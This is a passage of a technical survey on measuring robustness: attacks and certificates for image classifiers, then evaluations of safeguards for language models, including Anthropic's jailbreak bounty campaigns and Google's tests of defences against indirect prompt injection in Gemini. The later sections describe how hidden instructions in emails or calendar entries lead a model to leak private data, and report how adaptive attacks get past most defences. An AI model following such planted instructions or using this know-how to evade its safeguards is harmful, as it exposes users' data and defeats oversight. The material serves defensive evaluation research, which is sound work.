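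- APGD-CE, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points during its 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.
- APGD-DLR, which uses the same procedure with a different loss. It makes nine runs, each aimed at a different wrong class.
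- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. It also uses gradients and makes nine runs.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the class scores and sends up to 5,000 queries per image.

The second loss addresses a weakness of the usual loss, $-\log p$, whose gradient is almost zero when the probability $p$ of the correct class is almost 1. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

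$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the next two highest scores are 8 and 3. Then $p$ is about 0.88 and the DLR is −2/7. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged but brings $p$ within about $e^{-200}$ of 1, so a computer rounds the gradient of $-\log p$ to zero. The DLR is still −2/7, so the attack can continue. AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that targets a chosen wrong class.

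An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, since a real attacker could use whichever works. The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models under each attack and under all four together.

| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Neural level sets (2019) | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
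| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The choice of attack makes little difference for the first model. A designer who ran only APGD-CE on the second model would have reported almost twice its real robustness. FAB did not fool the third model on any image. Square Attack was the most effective attack on that model, but the other attacks fooled it on about 2 images in 100 that Square Attack had missed.

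Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used a test that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients per step. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

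Some of the largest drops in accuracy occurred where the original evaluation had used the wrong loss. One model trained with bilateral adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 58.6%. APGD-CE, which uses the usual cross-entropy loss, left it at 59.1% and appeared to confirm the result, but APGD-DLR reduced it to 33.6% and the full set of attacks to 29.4%. More steps with the cross-entropy loss would probably not have revealed this weakness.

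Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a final one.

### RobustBench's rules and current figures

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the figures that model designers report. On CIFAR-10, the main leaderboard allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, and another allows the whole image to move a straight-line distance of up to 0.5.

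RobustBench accepts a classifier only if it has generally non-zero gradients, gives the same output every time for the same input, and does not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the three kinds of design that Athalye and colleagues showed can prevent an attack from getting useful gradients. Entrants must also publish a paper and share the trained model. If they don't share the model, RobustBench may list the result temporarily, marked as unverified.

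The rules make the scores more reliable but exclude some defences that may be sound. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias and plan to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded designs.

AutoAttack also issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient attacks have run. Such a drop suggests the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of the k-Winners-Take-All model in the table. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once cut that model's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

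On 2 April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at 8/255 had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and 73.71% under attack. It was trained adversarially with 300 million synthetic images. The 2018 adversarial training model has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under attack, and an ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% and 0%. Defences have improved a great deal, but an attacker can still fool the best entry on at least a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

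The difference of about one point in clean accuracy between the best entry and the ordinary network probably understates how much making a model robust reduces its accuracy, because the ordinary network is much smaller. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust and ordinary models more systematically, finds that the most recent robust models have narrowed the accuracy gap but that it is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

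### Gains that disappeared under adapted attacks

A fixed test encourages designers to build models that do well on it. Even an honest designer who tries many ideas and keeps those that raise the AutoAttack score will sometimes keep one that only makes adversarial examples harder to find. RobustBench therefore accepts results from other attacks and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

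Several leaderboard entries are existing robust models with an added component. The table compares the original models with the modified ones to show what the addition achieved. MeanSparse removes small deviations of a network's internal signals from their average. The neural ODE block is an extra stage that should settle into nearly the same state despite small changes to its input.

| Original model and addition | Original model, best attack | Modified model, AutoAttack | Modified model, best attack |
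|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 entry, with MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, with MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, with a neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100 model, with MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All four additions seemed to help by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but under the best known attack, all four modified models did worse than the originals. The successful attack on MeanSparse used BPDA, the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. For the neural ODE block, it was enough to also try altered images made for the original model.

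The comparison is slightly unfair to the modified models, which faced more attacks than some of the originals. But extra attacks have made little difference to ordinary adversarially trained networks. Combining AutoAttack with another automated attack lowered the accuracy of eleven such CIFAR-10 entries by at most 0.13 points. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a newer attack, MALT, lowered the top entry's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%. AutoAttack's figures are therefore probably close to the truth for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but much less reliable for networks with an unusual added component.

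### Comparing the attacks themselves

Designers also tend to test their new attacks under favorable conditions. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations, using the same models and the same limit on computation, which counted every run of the classifier and every gradient calculation. When an attack reached the limit, the benchmark used the best altered image it had found, whereas many implementations return only the last one.

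Their score covers the whole security evaluation curve instead of a single budget. Let $\rho$ be clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the smallest budget at which all the attacks together reduce accuracy to zero. Let $A$ be the area under the curve for one attack, and $A^*$ the area when the best attack is chosen separately for each image. The score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

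If $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 9, $A^*$ is 3 and $A$ is 4.5, the attack scores 0.75. A score of 1 means that no other attack in the comparison found a smaller successful change for any image. Smaller changes may still exist, so even then the accuracy under attack is only an upper bound.

Only a few attacks outperformed the rest. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors and showed that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. Two designers could therefore test the same classifier with what they believe is the same attack and report different robustness. RobustBench avoids part of this problem by running one implementation on every entry.

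### Certifying an image with random noise

Randomised smoothing can provide the lower figure, certified accuracy, for networks of any design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier $g$ from an ordinary classifier $f$. To classify an image, $g$ adds random noise to it many times, runs $f$ on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

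The certification procedure has three steps. It first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class. It then classifies 100,000 new copies and uses the share that falls in that class to calculate a lower bound $p$ on the class's true probability. The bound may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%. If $p$ is above one half, the answer of $g$ cannot change within the straight-line distance

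$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and $R$ is 0.64. If $p$ is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

The proof considers what happens to the noisy copies when an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$. The whole cloud of copies moves by $d$ as well, and most of it overlaps with the old cloud if $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible $f$ divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Even then, the original class keeps a probability of at least

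$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.75. At a distance of 0.64, the probability reaches one half, where another class could win. The argument doesn't depend on how $f$ works, so it applies to any network.

The number of copies limits the distance that the method can certify. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on the probability is only $0.001^{1/n}$, because a larger sample might have included a few copies that disagree. The table gives the resulting distance for $\sigma = 0.5$.

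| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound $p$ | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

A classifier that gave the same answer for every image would be robust at any distance, but with 100,000 copies this procedure would certify it only to about 1.9. More noise increases the certified distance but also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best settings gave 49% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 and 12% at a distance of 3. Clean accuracy at those settings was 67% and 44% respectively.

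These distances are small compared with per-pixel budgets. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 requires a distance of 1.74. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the lower bound on the probability would have to be at least 99.975%, which is possible only if almost all copies of the image receive the same label.

The certificate applies to $g$, not to $f$. To form a bracket, a designer must also attack $g$, because an attack on $f$ alone gives the upper figure for a different classifier. The certificate also assumes that $g$ gives its true most common answer, which a deployed system can only estimate. Cohen and colleagues' prediction program abstains when the votes are too close. With 100 copies, it abstained on 12% of unaltered ImageNet images. An attacker could make abstention much more common by altering images so that the votes split more evenly, without causing a wrong answer.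 In a spam filter or face recognition system, that could amount to an availability attack.

### Certifying a network by limiting its slope

The networks with a limit $L$ in the first table use a method that needs no random copies. If the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, the certified distance is

$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ allows for an attacker who lowers one score while raising the other. To certify a distance of 0.14, a network with $L = 1$ needs a margin of 0.2, but one with $L = 128$ needs a margin of nearly 26, which is why its certified accuracy was below 1%.

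Designers usually calculate $L$ by finding the most that each layer can stretch a distance and multiplying these limits. This can greatly overstate the slope of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, but multiplying their limits gives 4, so the certified distance would be a quarter of what it should be. A network can also be much less steep around ordinary images than at its steepest point. These two effects probably explain most of the 32-point gap for $L = 128$.

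Layers that preserve all distances exactly avoid the multiplication problem, because each has a limit of 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a method that trains such layers with less computation and corrects the small errors that build up during training. The method scaled to ImageNet networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. At a distance of 1, certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than for earlier networks of this type and was still rising with model size.

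### A narrow bracket on a weak classifier

One network on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard has been measured both by attack and by proof at a perturbation size of 8/255. Its designers trained this small five-layer network so that they could verify it. It classifies 32.64% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, and a proof guarantees correct classification for 32.24%, a difference of about 40 of the 10,000 images.

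For each of those 40 images, either AutoAttack missed an altered image that would fool the network, or none exists and the proof was too weak to show it. Proofs for such networks commonly calculate, layer by layer, a range that contains every value an attacker could produce. These ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, if two signals are always equal and vary between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a method that treats them separately allows anything from −1 to 1. Later layers can magnify the error. Training the network to keep its ranges narrow makes the proof succeed more often but also restricts what the network can learn. This network has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

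For a similar MNIST network, most of the gap between proven and measured robust accuracy came from a weak attack. Its designers had proved 93.32% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 per pixel value and measured 96.38% under their own attack, a gap of 3.06 points. AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy to 93.96%, closing about four fifths of the gap. Nearly all of that improvement came from Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so the gradient-based attacks had failed on images that could be attacked successfully.

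The best entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has no published lower bound there, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 73.71%. It is probably near the top of that range, because extra attacks have barely changed the results for similar networks. Most designers would reasonably prefer it to a network that is proven to be right on 32% of images under attack but is wrong on more than half of unaltered images. The proof would matter more in an application where a single successful attack does serious harm and the network can refuse to answer when it cannot certify an image.

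### Cost and model size

AutoAttack needs about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries for an image that survives all four attacks, and fewer if an early attack succeeds. Randomised smoothing needs no gradients, but it runs the network 100,100 times for every image it certifies, which takes perhaps ten times as much computing as AutoAttack. On a single graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or about 42 hours for the whole test set. An ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and they certified a sample of only 500. Limiting the network's slope moves most of the computing into training, since certifying an image then takes one run of the network and a division.

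| Method | Figure it gives | Work per image | Examples of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Upper | Up to about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries | WideResNet-94-16, a very wide 94-layer network, on CIFAR-10 |
| Randomised smoothing | Lower, with up to 0.1% chance of error per image | 100,100 runs | 110 layers on CIFAR-10, 50 layers on ImageNet |
| Limited slope | Lower, with certainty | One run | 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet |
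| Layer-by-layer ranges | Lower, with certainty | Depends on the method | Five layers on CIFAR-10 |
| Exact verification | Both | Grows too fast for large networks | About 100,000 internal signals, as of 2019 |

Exact verification would eliminate the gap between the attack and proof figures, because it either finds an altered image that fools the network or proves that none exists. Cohen and colleagues report that even networks of the size in the table could be verified exactly only after training that limited what they could learn. The methods that work on large networks leave some images undecided, and model size alone does not determine how many. LipNeXt has hundreds of times as many parameters as a typical small verified network, but its certificates cover only straight-line distances, so they provide no lower bound on accuracy for the 8/255 leaderboard unless the certified distance is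 at least 1.74.

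## Classifiers that guard language models

Users can send a large language model any text, so an evaluation has no equivalent of the pixel limits used for images. Developers often guard the model with classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, or that detect instructions an outsider has hidden in a document the model reads. No proof covers every possible text, so developers pay people to attack these classifiers, or run programs that search for attacks, to estimate how well the classifiers will resist attack. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, have published such evaluations of their own safeguards.

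### Paid attackers against a prototype

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a safeguard that Anthropic built from two classifiers. One checks the user's request. The other scores the answer as the model produces each token (a word or part of a word) and stops the output if the score passes a threshold. Both are language models trained mainly on examples that another model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. In this test the forbidden topics concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

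Sharma and colleagues assumed that the attacker wanted a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. They chose this goal because a person without expertise would need many reliable answers to carry out a complex process. The test therefore gives less evidence about how often a single answer might leak.

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told the attackers how the system was built and asked them to get the model to answer ten questions. It paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions were answered, and $95,000 in total.

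To grade the answers, Sharma and colleagues collected replies to the same questions from a model without safeguards. They turned the main points of those replies into a checklist for each question, and a language model scored the participants' answers against it. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the unguarded model's replies. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

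No report among the 113 had all ten questions answered at half the unguarded model's level of detail, although nine had more than six answered. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no report had more than five questions answered, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. An easier set of ten questions might have produced a complete success, since only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

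One report at first seemed to answer everything, because a fault in the surrounding software could send the user up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this report against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but an attacker doesn't care which component fails, so the count was arguably one for the system as a whole.

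### The version people attacked was not the one for release

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it impossible to deploy at that setting. A classifier with such a low threshold for refusing is also harder to get past.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, for chemical weapons only, and tested it automatically.

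| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | About 183 active participants | 5,681 prepared attempts |
| Attackers could adapt to this version | Yes | No |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Over 95% of attempts refused, against 14% without the classifiers |
| Refusals in ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |

The prepared attempts used techniques and text changes that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the training data, and some came from their own attacks on earlier prototypes. This makes the 95% more informative than a result on familiar attacks would be, but nobody searched for weaknesses in the later version. The 0.38-point increase in refusals represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points from sampling error alone.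 The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

No single system had both the prototype's robustness and the later version's low refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by replaying a random tenth of the prompts from the human test. Of these, 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Fewer still succeeded against an improved system, which refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. But the participants had aimed their prompts at the prototype, so Sharma and colleagues caution that the improved system's result may not be representative.

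### What zero successes rule out

Suppose that each of $n$ independent trials succeeds with the same probability $p$. The chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still plausible after $n$ failures:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To apply the bound to the prototype, the designer has to decide what counts as a trial.

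| One trial is | $n$ | 95% upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A submitted report | 113 | 2.7% per report |
| An active participant | 183 | 1.6% per participant |
| An hour of effort | 4,720 | 0.06% per hour |

Even taken at face value, this is a weak guarantee. If the true chance were 1.6% per participant, a second group of 183 equally able people would have a 95% chance of including at least one who succeeded. One success may be enough, because the person who finds a universal attack can publish it.

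The trials were not independent either, because people try the same well-known ideas and each query builds on the one before. If all 183 participants had tried the same ten ideas, the test would have been worth little more than ten trials. Participants averaged about 26 hours each, and an attack that takes one person 100 hours to develop will rarely turn up in such a test, however many people take part. The total number of hours is also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warn that self-reports may have inflated it.

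Anthropic also selected the participants for experience, available time and ethical judgement, so they were not a random sample of future attackers. Answers with half the detail were enough to earn the reward, which gave participants little reason to look for stronger attacks. These differences probably make the estimate too optimistic about determined experts. However, it may be too pessimistic about ordinary misusers, who would not know how the system was built or which of their answers were correct.

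The count of zero successes depends on the threshold Sharma and colleagues chose. If success had meant answering more than six questions at half detail, nine of the 113 reports (8%) would have succeeded.

Sharma and colleagues also used the best participant's result to estimate real harm. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a process. If the process has ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and its result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If an attack always works on some kinds of question and never on others, an attacker whose process needs only the first kind will get all ten answers.

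### Later campaigns and a production system

Anthropic repeated the human test on newer systems, with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack gets answers to more than five of the eight questions at half detail.

| System | Queries from attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
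|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The first row describes a version of the 2025 design with a refusal rate low enough for public use. Four attacks defeated it on every question at half detail, after what the attackers reported as an average of 27 hours' work. The questions and rewards had changed since the first campaign, so the higher threshold for refusing may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, the prototype's zero would have been a wrong estimate for the deployed design.

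The third row shows how much the result depends on who attacks the system. No one in the reward programme got all eight questions answered in full detail, but experts outside it found universal attacks on the same system. They used automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues describe as substantial effort.

The production system first runs a linear classifier, which needs very little compute, on the internal signals of the guarded model. If the score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier that needs more compute also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The whole system uses 3.5% as much compute as the classifiers in the first row. Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate on live traffic in December 2025 and estimate that attackers spent 1,736 hours on the system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours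 to find.

Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of the four. The counts support this, but not decisively. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would produce 1.1 universal attacks on average, and none about a third of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems by replacing four of the questions, giving attackers sample questions with their checklists, and shifting the rewards towards universal attacks. The absence of universal attacks is therefore compatible with a system that is much better or only slightly better.

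### Instructions hidden in retrieved data

The people who attacked Claude typed their own requests, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party. For example, a user asks the model to summarise recent emails, and one of them contains instructions to send the user's private information to the attacker. The model may follow these instructions because it doesn't reliably separate the user's instructions from the text it was asked to process.

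*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets out an explicit attacker model. The attacker wants Gemini to call a particular function with the user's private information, for example to send that information in an email. The attacker controls some of the data that Gemini retrieves but not the user's request. The attacker may know what the user is likely to ask and which functions Gemini can call, but does not know the private information. The paper uses "grey-box access" to mean that the attacker can obtain or approximate the probabilities behind Gemini's output.

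Let $z$ be the hidden text, $u$ the user's request, $d$ the conversation with its private information, and $M$ the model. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(M(u,d,z),\,d)\big]$$

where $A$ is 1 if the output contains the intended function call with the correct private information in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. The maximum stands outside the expectation, as it does for poisoning, because the attacker has to write one text that works across many conversations. This success measure is much more exact than a checklist for harmful answers. A program can check whether the call contains the right passport number.

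Shi and colleagues wrote 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario. Three automated search methods (Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP) developed hidden texts on some of the conversations, and the researchers measured success on 500 others. TAP is black-box and the other two are grey-box. The researchers assumed that Gemini always retrieves the attacker's text. With no defence, at least one method succeeded in more than 70% of the test conversations in every scenario, and it cost the attacker less than $10.

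### Fixed and adapted attacks on eight defences

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0. The first four change what the model reads:

- adding a description and examples of such attacks to the prompt;
- spotlighting, which puts markers throughout the retrieved text and tells the model not to trust instructions between them;
- having another model paraphrase the retrieved text;
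- adding a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information.

The other four are detectors. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Self-reflection uses Gemini itself to detect whether an attack has taken place. The retrieved data classifier is a separate model that compares the retrieved text with Gemini's response. The user instruction classifier compares the response with the user's request and doesn't use the retrieved text. For detectors, an attack counts as successful only if Gemini makes the call and the detector doesn't flag the attack.

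Each cell of the table gives two success rates, in percent, for attacks that use a calendar entry to try to extract a passport number. The first is for fixed attacks developed against undefended Gemini, and the second is for attacks developed against Gemini with that defence in place.

| Defence | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Examples of attacks | 46.2 → 59.8 | 34.4 → 66.6 | 67.6 → 98.4 |
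| Spotlighting | 18.0 → 82.4 | 13.0 → 64.8 | 75.2 → 82.2 |
| Paraphrasing | 53.0 → 31.2 | 17.6 → 4.8 | 77.4 → 95.2 |
| Warning | 5.8 → 8.4 | 0.2 → 0 | 1.2 → 10.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 65.4 → 75.0 | 97.8 → 68.0 | 99.8 → 62.4 |
| Self-reflection | 44.2 → 54.6 | 21.2 → 66.2 | 18.0 → 26.0 |
| Retrieved data classifier | 68.2 → 5.0 | 0.4 → 14.8 | 37.6 → 10.8 |
| User instruction classifier | 0.2 → 0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 3.0 |

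Adapting the attack often made a large difference. Spotlighting stopped more than 80% of the fixed Actor Critic and Beam Search attacks, but most of the adapted versions succeeded. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, the adapted attack did at least as well as the fixed one.

In the other eight cases, the adapted attack did worse than the fixed one, which, as with image classifiers, is a sign that the search failed. The clearest case is the retrieved data classifier, where the best adapted attack succeeded 14.8% of the time and the best fixed attack 68.2%. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search a poor signal even though they are not robust. Judged by the higher of the two success rates, only two defences did well, the user instruction classifier at 3.0% and the warning at 10.8%. Against each of the other six, the best attack succeeded at least 66% of the time.

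*The Attacker Moves Second*, a re-test by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from several laboratories, found that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

A classifier that keeps the attack success rate low can still be unusable if it flags too many harmless actions. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the user instruction classifier does this, so it could have the same problem as Anthropic's prototype. They also expect it to miss attacks whose aim resembles what the user asked for. In earlier tests with Gemini 1.5, the retrieved data classifier flagged 31% of harmless cases with one version of the model and 82% with another. The harmless cases were spam emails, and the classifier had been built to find unsafe content, so these rates probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary mail. The retrieved data classifier also reads the attacker's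 text, which could contain instructions aimed at the classifier.

For Gemini 2.5, Google added examples of attacks with correct responses to the model's training. On 1,799 prompts with hidden texts developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. When Shi and colleagues ran new searches against Gemini 2.5, TAP succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the old attacks. Across both scenarios and all three methods, success fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 lowered that rate to 6.2%.

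### One attempt or fifteen

A fixed list of attacks also tests only one attempt at a time. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, has one language model attack another over 15 rounds. The attacker sees the earlier responses and can change its approach, while the defender treats every round as a new conversation. The benchmark has 21 scenarios in which the defender is an agent, a model that carries out tasks and reads outside content. Automatic checks cover prohibited disclosures, decisions and simulated actions.

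When Jain and colleagues scored only the first round, attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time. Over all 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3–19.0% of the time. A single-round test would therefore have made these defenders look almost perfectly safe. But part of the increase may come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 15 independent attempts will succeed 14% of the time. Real attackers can usually make repeated attempts too.

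The choice of attacker also mattered, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best single model. Averages over the 21 tasks hid specific weaknesses, so they tell a company that deploys an agent for one task little. Overall, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3% of contests and against GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, which Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. In one scenario, however, they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The 95% intervals, 36–80% and 1–30%, are wide but do not overlap.

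### Success, budget and harm without agreed definitions

Anthropic and Google each had to define success for themselves, as do most researchers in this area. In *Position*, a position paper at ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, where a decade of work has not solved the basic problem. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and two, Carlini and Tramèr, had taken part in the re-tests of image defences.

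An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong label. Harmful text has no formal definition, and Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Researchers therefore use language models as judges. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, which overstates the danger. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge. And if a safeguard works in much the same way as the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, so the safeguard will appear nearly perfect. This last risk is relevant to Anthropic's tests, in which language models both guarded the answers and graded them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading had trouble telling harmless knowledge from useful help and could err in either direction.

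It is also difficult to set an attack budget for these classifiers. A limit on pixel changes makes sense for images because the right label depends on the picture, and replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. A forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the user typed, so the input has no natural limit. If every text is allowed, the worst-case error for a question is 1 whenever some text obtains the answer. Such a text probably exists for most safeguards, so this measure can't distinguish good safeguards from bad ones. Hours, queries and rewards are more useful budgets, though unlike pixel limits they depend on the attacker's skill.

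The search for attacks is also weaker. Text changes in whole words or tokens, so gradients are less useful for finding attacks than they are with images. According to Rando and colleagues, skilled people still find better attacks than programs do. A developer therefore can't rely on a standard set of attacks to estimate robustness accurately, although this is possible for ordinary adversarially trained image classifiers. Outsiders often can't check the developer's estimate either, because companies change their systems without announcing it.

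Rando and colleagues consider several objections, including that the field has become harder because it now studies real attacks instead of artificial ones. Another is that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce failures enough, and they cite Anthropic's classifiers as an example. They accept that such systems protect users but object that complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous testing. A further objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They reply that this is progress on typical attacks and hardly any on the worst case. The criticism is fair, but a company may reasonably care about typical attacks too. A safeguard that increases the time an attack takes from minutes to 30 hours will deter many people, even if an expert can still succeed.

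They recommend that scientific work study smaller problems with formal definitions. Google's test comes close to this, since a program can decide whether an attack has succeeded and the attacker's powers are stated in advance. But its scenario is narrow. Shi and colleagues tested attacks that need only one extra function call, and they expect that the warning and the classifiers are overfitted to that setting and may do worse against attacks that chain several calls.

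## How simulated attackers compare with real ones

Nearly every attacker described so far was a simulation, a researcher or a paid tester. Estimates based on them predict what happens after release only if real attackers want similar things and have similar options. Several researchers with access to deployed systems think real attackers don't much resemble the ones that research on neural networks usually assumes.

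### What real attackers can change

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no convincing example of a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes too small for a person to notice. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only slightly. RobustBench still makes this assumption, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. The table lists the options that Gilmer and colleagues distinguish.

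| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The original input, with no visible change | None found |
| The content of a particular input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An ordinary appearance | Entering a building in disguise, past a face recognition system and guards |
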